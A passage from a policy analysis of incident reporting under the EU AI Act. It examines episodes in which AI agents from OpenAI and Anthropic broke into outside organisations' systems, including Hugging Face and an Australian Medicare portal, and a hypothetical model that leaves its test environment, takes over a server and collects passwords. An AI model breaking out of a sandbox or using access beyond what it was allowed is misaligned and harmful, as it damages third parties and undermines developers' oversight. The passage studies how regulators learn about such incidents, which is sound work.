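Under the broad reading of the Code, the first two answers would become yes if the breaches were serious. The other answers might not change, because it is unclear whether the agents broke into either site.

If OpenAI did report the wiki, it probably went further than the law required. Hennis suggests that the Code makes such voluntary reporting easier for a company by assuring it that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI had also just told the public that it needed to disclose more, so relying on a narrow definition in the same week would have looked odd.

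Hennis also notes that the Code's list of monitoring methods includes watching public forums, where these agents were writing. A signatory does not have to use every method, but OpenAI might have noticed thousands of posts sooner if it had used that one.

### Events before 2 August 2026

All four episodes began during the year when the reporting duty applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it. The Commission can now ask about them, but its power to impose fines for them is less certain, because EU law does not allow penalties for conduct that carried none at the time.

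This gives a company only limited protection, because failing to report is an omission that continues after the event. If, contrary to the analysis above, RubyGems was a serious breach and OpenAI first learned of it from the researchers on 11 September, the Code's deadline would have been 16 September. According to the Commission, the company had still not filed a report on 18 September. The agents acted in May, but the failure to report would have occurred six weeks after enforcement began.

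The wiki is a harder case because OpenAI's leadership knew about it for weeks before 5 September, so they may have learned of it before or after 2 August. If they learned of it before, the company could argue that its failure to report fell in the first year, when the AI Office had promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith. The Commission could answer that the company still had a duty to report on 3 August. No court has decided how the transition works.

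### The argument that later incidents may escape the rule

Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

The first half of this claim is easier to dispute, because it holds only if the Act covers the test and one of the listed harms occurred. American officials and lawyers have had similar difficulty applying state laws. California's officials said the attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI, while LawAI, a legal research institute, calls the position under the laws of California, New York and Illinois "far from clear".

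The second half is persuasive, because small changes to the facts would remove the duty. Suppose an unreleased model, from a training run that has produced no product yet, leaves its test environment in March 2027. It takes control of a server at a furniture company, collects three employees' passwords and copies some designs. Its actions are much the same as those of the agents at Hugging Face. But Article 2(8) may exclude the test, three employees are not a large scale, and the furniture company still has its designs. The provider could reasonably conclude that the Act requires no report.

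The furniture company might not notice the intrusion either, in which case the only people who know about it may be those who benefit from a narrow reading of the reporting requirement. Hugging Face did notice the intrusion into its own systems, and it went public before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI therefore had little chance of keeping the event quiet by the time it had to decide whether to report it.

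The AI Office's interest is in a model that can take over a server without permission, and the value of what the model happens to find there is a poor guide to what it could do next. Someone who favours a harm trigger could answer that stolen furniture designs are a matter for the victim and the police, and that the AI Office should spend its time on larger dangers. That is fair about the designs, but it does not address the model's ability to take over a server. The present rule can cover such an event, but whether it does depends largely on luck.

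GovAI recommends that lawmakers expressly include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. EU lawmakers would have to amend Article 2(8) or add an exception to it, because the Commission cannot change the exclusion through guidance. This change would remove the doubt about testing, but the furniture case would still involve none of the listed harms.

### The delay in the Australian Medicare case

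OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had accessed the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI notified the Commission within three days of tracing the attack to its agents.

The Code did not oblige OpenAI to tell Australia anything, but its five-day deadline is a useful benchmark for the delay. Even if the company learned of the access on 31 August, five days would have ended on 5 September. If it learned on 10 August, which fits Fischer and Presta's account that it took a month, the delay was 31 days.

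It is doubtful that it also had to report to the AI Office. As worded, Article 3(49) covers harm in Australia, but none of the four harms it lists is likely to apply if the agent saw no individual records, and a statistics portal mostly holds totals, such as the number of claims for a type of treatment. Under the broad reading, a signatory would report the access only if it considered the breach serious.

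The two cases suggest that OpenAI acted faster when the victim had already gone public. The difference may also be because the Hugging Face attack was larger and therefore more urgent, or because OpenAI had a known contact in Brussels but wrote to the Australian government through a general inbox. Anthropic found its own three breaches and announced them, which counts against the idea that companies act only under outside pressure. Even so, a duty to report by a fixed deadline makes the most difference in cases like Medicare, where nobody outside the company knows about the incident.

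### The Commission's requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's law firm represents GPAI providers and could see the process first-hand, and because 29 August was a Saturday. The Office may also have sent the requests in more than one batch.

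According to Mondaq, one of the two sets of questions dealt with safety and security, including independent evaluations and how providers monitor a model once it is on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

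According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported five days later that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks on outside organisations. According to Constantin's account of that report, both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

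The Office sent both companies more specific questions on 6 November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Office asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had received incident reports but did not have an overall view.

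In November, the AI Office asked how many incidents there had been since the spring. It would not have needed to ask if the incident reports had worked as an early warning system. The companies may still have complied with the law, because the Act requires them to report serious incidents but not to provide a total.

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* (2026) says that the Commission had sent two requests to each company and received the replies on 24 November. Two requests would fit the August and November dates. Bloomberg instead reports that the Commission approached both companies in October, though this may have been less formal contact.

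Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people who asked not to be named, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By then, The Future Society and other civil society groups had written to EU leaders, asking for the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, the groups also objected that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations.

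The proceedings might not settle what providers have to report. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would fall under Article 55(1)(b). To win, the Commission would have to overcome the research exemption and show that the companies had assessed the risks of their tests badly. It would not have to show that any of the attacks was a serious incident, so providers could still be unsure whether to report similar attacks.

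## Whether wider reporting yields more knowledge than burden

A wider duty would bring the AI Office more reports, but officials would learn more only if the reports were honest and comparable, and if officials had time to read them. Public collections already contain thousands of AI incidents, yet it is difficult to tell from them whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

### How the public databases collect cases

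Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018 because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. Its editors find cases mostly in the press, give each incident a number and attach the related reports. In May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports (McGregor, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, 2026). There are far fewer incidents, because several reports often describe the same one. The newest incident at the end of July was number 1618 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026).

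According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service supplies the monitor with about 1,000 AI-related events a day, each a cluster of articles about the same event. A small language model removes those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the monitor displays each event under the most common label among its articles.

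The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,011 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026, up from about 17,991 at the start of October, an increase of roughly 24 entries a day. The list is much longer than McGregor's, partly because it includes events that have not harmed anyone.

### Why the counts cannot show how risky AI is

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. This 55% rise could mean that AI became more harmful, that more people used it, or that editors and journalists looked harder for incidents.

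What the editors notice strongly affects which incidents are added. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a small country, because Atherton noticed reports of faked election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Some of the newly added incidents were also several years old.

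The OECD's automated method has different problems. The items it classes as hazards include a new Israeli cruise missile, a central banker's warning about jobs and the risk section of Anthropic's share prospectus. Articles that appear more than four days after an event may become a separate entry. For instance, a September lawsuit over the July attack on Hugging Face has its own entry.

Dividing incident counts by the total amount of AI news helps a little. The conference presentation *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) reports that the number of incidents in the OECD's data is rising while their share of all AI-related events is stable. But the amount of AI news is a poor measure of AI use. Press attention also shifts between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the entries into 14 themes and found that coverage of some was growing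 relative to others, which doesn't necessarily mean that their share of the harm was growing.

### Separating harm from use

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) identifies four problems with raw incident counts and proposes a remedy for each.

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Analysts define cases differently | Fix in advance who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period |
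| A more harmful system looks the same as a more widely used one | Estimate harm and exposure separately |
| Missing data looks like an absence of harm | Grade the evidence, and give no answer if it is too weak |
| Totals depend on how many cases people report | Compare two periods, so that a constant bias cancels out |

They then compare the trend in use with the trend in harm per use. A risk is "escalating" if both are rising, "mitigating" if use rises while harm per use falls, "concentrating" if use falls while harm per use rises, and "receding" if both are falling. Anything too uncertain is "unclassifiable".

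Their main example concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The harmful event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, whether or not the person is later injured.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
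| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

On these estimates, conversations became less likely to be harmful, although the total number of harmful ones still grew. Somebody who saw only the first row would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as mitigating, but that classification has a probability of only 58.6% in their own simulation.

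The result also depends heavily on OpenAI, which published figures on how often its models responded badly. The estimate applies those figures to every chatbot in the United States. If other companies improved more slowly, the real share for 2025 would be higher. This is a good reason to ask all providers for usage figures along with their incident reports. Without usage figures, the AI Office would have the same difficulty as the public databases.

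The method works less well for deliberate attacks, because attackers do not disclose how often they try. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Better breach reports would therefore help much more with individual cases than with estimating an overall rate.

### Near-miss reports in aviation

Aviation has long collected reports of events that hurt nobody. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

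The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by paying NASA to run a confidential reporting system, which opened in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything they think affects safety, and they now send about 100,000 reports a year. NASA removes their names. A pilot who reports an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days will usually escape a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

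Even with this protection, many events probably go unreported. In 2007 the Associated Press reported that a NASA telephone survey of about 24,000 pilots had found near-collisions and runway incursions to be at least twice as common as the government's other monitoring systems showed. The National Research Council later criticised the survey's methods, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Collecting data on near misses doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that helicopters and airliners had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times in just over three years. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had the data but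 had not moved the helicopter route.

The TWA crash is the strongest evidence here for sharing near misses between AI developers, because a warning that stays inside one company can't protect another company's customers. NASA's method of keeping reporters anonymous is harder to copy. It can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a report about an unreleased model that broke out of a particular kind of test might have come from only two or three companies. A developer may also replace a model within months, so lessons about it go out of date faster than lessons about an airport, and an annual digest would be too slow.

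### Reports on medical devices

In the United States, a medical device maker must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would probably cause a death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline is normally 30 days, but it is five working days for the most urgent cases. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year.

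The FDA may still not hear of every device problem. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that serious problems were less likely to reach it than minor ones. Congress later required hospitals, too, to report deaths and serious injuries, so the figure is a poor guide to reporting today. But it shows that when only manufacturers have to report, the regulator can miss most problems with their products. Article 55 has the same weakness, because it places no duty on the hospital in our example.

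The FDA's handling of surgical staplers shows how reducing the reporting burden can hide a device's risks. The agency let some manufacturers summarise familiar problems in periodic reports, which it kept out of its public database. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that the public database listed 84 stapler injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while a separate, hidden database listed nearly 10,000. Surgeons who checked the public figures would have thought staplers much safer than they were. The FDA ended the programme that year, released the old reports and later imposed stricter rules on staplers. It now lets manufacturers submit quarterly summaries of certain malfunctions, but not of deaths or serious injuries, and makes those summaries public.

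The rule on malfunctions would suit AI well because it covers near misses, but only those that are severe enough. Judging by the stapler case, summaries of AI near misses should never include injuries, and the AI Office should publish totals even if it keeps the details confidential.

### Breach notices under EU law

The GDPR requires organisations to report a personal data breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. DLA Piper counted an average of 363 breach notices a day across Europe in the year to January 2025, or about 130,000 in total.

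Many breach notices under the GDPR concern small mistakes. Ireland's data protection authority received 7,781 valid notices in 2024, and about half involved letters or emails sent to the wrong person. In September 2018, a few months after the GDPR took effect, the British authority said that about a third of the 500 calls it received each week concerned breaches too minor to report. Companies feared fines and were unsure where the threshold was, so they reported to be safe.

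Elsewhere, companies probably report too little. The Netherlands received about 33,000 notices in 2024, while Italy, with more than three times the population, received about 2,000. Per person, the Netherlands received roughly 50 times as many. Differences in business or technology can hardly explain all of that gap, since the same law applies in both countries.

Feedback can also be slow. Facebook notified the Irish authority in September 2018 of a breach that affected about 29 million accounts, and it repaired the flaw soon after discovering it. The authority did not issue its decision until December 2024, when it fined the company €251 million, including €8 million for an incomplete notice. The case shows that authorities will punish a poor report, but the decision came far too late to help other companies avoid the same flaw.

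DORA, the EU's rules for financial firms, uses numerical tests to reduce uncertainty about the threshold. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists several of them, including whether an incident affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasts longer than 24 hours, or costs more than €100,000. Firms must also combine related incidents that have the same root cause. The Commission could define a "serious" breach under the Code in a similar way, but counting users would not be enough, because an agent that takes over one server may affect no clients and still reveal a dangerous ability.

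### What makes a company report

McGregor (2026) wrote in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he had hoped companies would contribute to a shared collection of incidents, but that this had largely not happened. He blames liability. A careful written account of how a product hurt someone would be especially useful evidence for a claimant, and American courts can order a company to hand it over. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

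He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That may get more faults repaired, but an engineer told only to "cap the dose" will not know why, and an official who later asks for the history may find very little. The Code helps offset this problem by requiring signatories to keep incident records for five years.

Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that doesn't stop a claimant from using the facts in it. EU law gives companies narrow protection against self-incrimination. In *Orkem*, a competition case from 1989, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and documents from a company but may not force it to admit an infringement. The Commission should therefore be able to demand a list of dates and model outputs. A root cause analysis comes closer to a forced admission if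 the company has to explain that it knew a safeguard was broken.

Penalties for concealing an incident deter a company only if it thinks it might be caught. Suppose a company expects a report to cost it €2 million in legal work and bad publicity, and expects to lose €40 million if somebody exposes an incident it concealed. On cost alone, it should report once the chance of exposure is above 5%. When an agent attacks another company, the chance is often higher than 5%, because the victim has its own logs. Outsiders discovered three of the four episodes of summer 2026, so companies may now expect exposure more than they used to. When thieves copy a developer's weights, or a dangerous test result stays on its servers, the chance may be well below 5% unless an employee speaks up.

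A wider duty would help that employee, because EU whistleblower protection for AI depends on an infringement. If the law required a summary of near misses, leaving one out would be an infringement.

McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents. Governments already know how to collect information about software flaws, and companies resist reporting flaws less than they resist reporting harm. This is a practical argument for a conduct trigger, but it wouldn't justify leaving out deaths, which the Act already covers.

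### Whether the AI Office could read the reports

The Commission unit that supervises the most capable models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* puts the number at 37 and adds that the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. A Commission official told Dagens PS that the whole AI Office employs about 145 people. The Dagens PS article, *EU blir världens AI-polis*, attributes slow recruitment largely to salaries that cannot compete with those of AI companies.

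Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase enforcement staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Criticism of the resources and pace of enforcement continued into October, as Uuk noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

The staff also have to evaluate models, read safety frameworks and prepare any proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. If nine of the 36 work on incident reports for 220 days a year each, they have 1,980 working days between them. Suppose also that 15 providers fall under Article 55, a full report takes ten days to assess, and a quarterly summary takes five. The table compares three designs using these invented figures.

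| Design | What arrives in a year | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm only | 60 full reports | 600 |
| Serious harm, plus a separate notice for every unsanctioned act by an agent | 60 full reports and 171,000 notices | 4,400 |
| Serious harm and serious breaches, plus quarterly summaries of near misses | 120 full reports and 60 summaries | 1,500 |

The figure of 171,000 notices is based on each developer recording 950 events a month, as in the earlier example based on British test results. If an official spent ten minutes on each notice, which is hardly enough to read it, the work would still take more than twice the time available. Quarterly summaries fit within that time, but with little to spare. If a full report took 20 days instead of ten, the third design would need 2,700 days and the unit would fall behind.

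Other developers benefit from incident reports only if the AI Office tells them what it has learned. There seems to be no public record of the Office doing this. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the reports made under Articles 55 and 73, and the July amendments did not create one. A two-page warning every quarter, with company names removed where possible, would be a modest start.

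### Designs that combine the three triggers

In EU aviation, Regulation 376/2014 already requires airlines and their staff to report listed significant events within 72 hours, and sets up voluntary reporting for everything else. It protects people who report honest mistakes but not those guilty of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. When a report reveals a real or possible safety risk, the airline must send its authority the first results of its analysis within 30 days.

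A similar arrangement for AI could have four parts:

- **Urgent reports** of serious harm and serious breaches, with the Code's deadlines.
- **Short notices** when a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, and always before release.
- **Quarterly summaries** of near misses and unsanctioned conduct, with the number of cases, the amount of use or testing, the methods of detection and a few full examples.
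- **A confidential channel for staff**, run by a body that cannot fine their employer.

The last part follows NASA's example. Engineers may hesitate to report a problem they only half understand to an Office that could open proceedings over it. The body receiving these reports would have to forward any that described a threat to life, and company staff would need to know this before reporting to it.

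The main objection to quarterly summaries is that a company could move an embarrassing incident into one by calling it a near miss. The AI Office would need the power to request the underlying records for a random sample of cases, and should use it. If 5% of cases were misclassified, checking 20 from each summary would give it a 64% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). Over four quarterly checks, it would catch a company that kept misclassifying cases at that rate about 98% of the time.

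Some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, have no clear beginning. For these, Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alert when losses exceed a set tolerance. For example, a developer might find that its chatbot normally responds badly in 8% of conversations about self-harm. If that rate had not changed, a random sample of 2,000 such conversations would rarely show more than 9.2%, so a result of 11% would be a good reason to tell the AI Office within days instead of waiting for the next summary.

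This method needs a common definition of a bad response, which the industry doesn't have. It would also never flag a harm that stays high. The AI Office could set an absolute limit as well, but it would have to decide how much harm is too much, since neither the Act nor the Code gives a figure.

### What would show that one design works better

The number of reports is a bad measure of success because it rises both when companies become more honest and when their models get worse. It would be more useful to know how many incidents the AI Office never hears about. Researchers who count wild animals estimate the ones they haven't seen by comparing two separate samples, and the same method could work for incidents.

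Suppose developers report 20 serious breaches in a year, outsiders discover 15, and five appear on both lists. If the lists are independent, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5, or 60, so developers reported a third of them. But a company is more likely to report a breach that a journalist has already found, so the lists would not be fully independent. This increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, so 60 would probably be a minimum.

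The AI Office could also record how long before the first harm each warning arrived, and whether the warning led to a correction, a request for information or an alert to other developers. The extra work would be worthwhile if near-miss summaries regularly described faults months before anyone was hurt, and somebody acted on the summaries. If two years of summaries led to no action, either the reporting threshold would be too low or the Office would be too busy to use them. Records of staff time would help show which.

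The clearest sign of learning would be that a fault reported by one developer stopped appearing at the others. With perhaps 15 providers and a few serious incidents a year, a statistical comparison of two reporting designs could take a decade. Officials would learn sooner by examining each serious incident in detail to identify which earlier event would have warned them, which reporting trigger would have covered it, and what they would have done in response.
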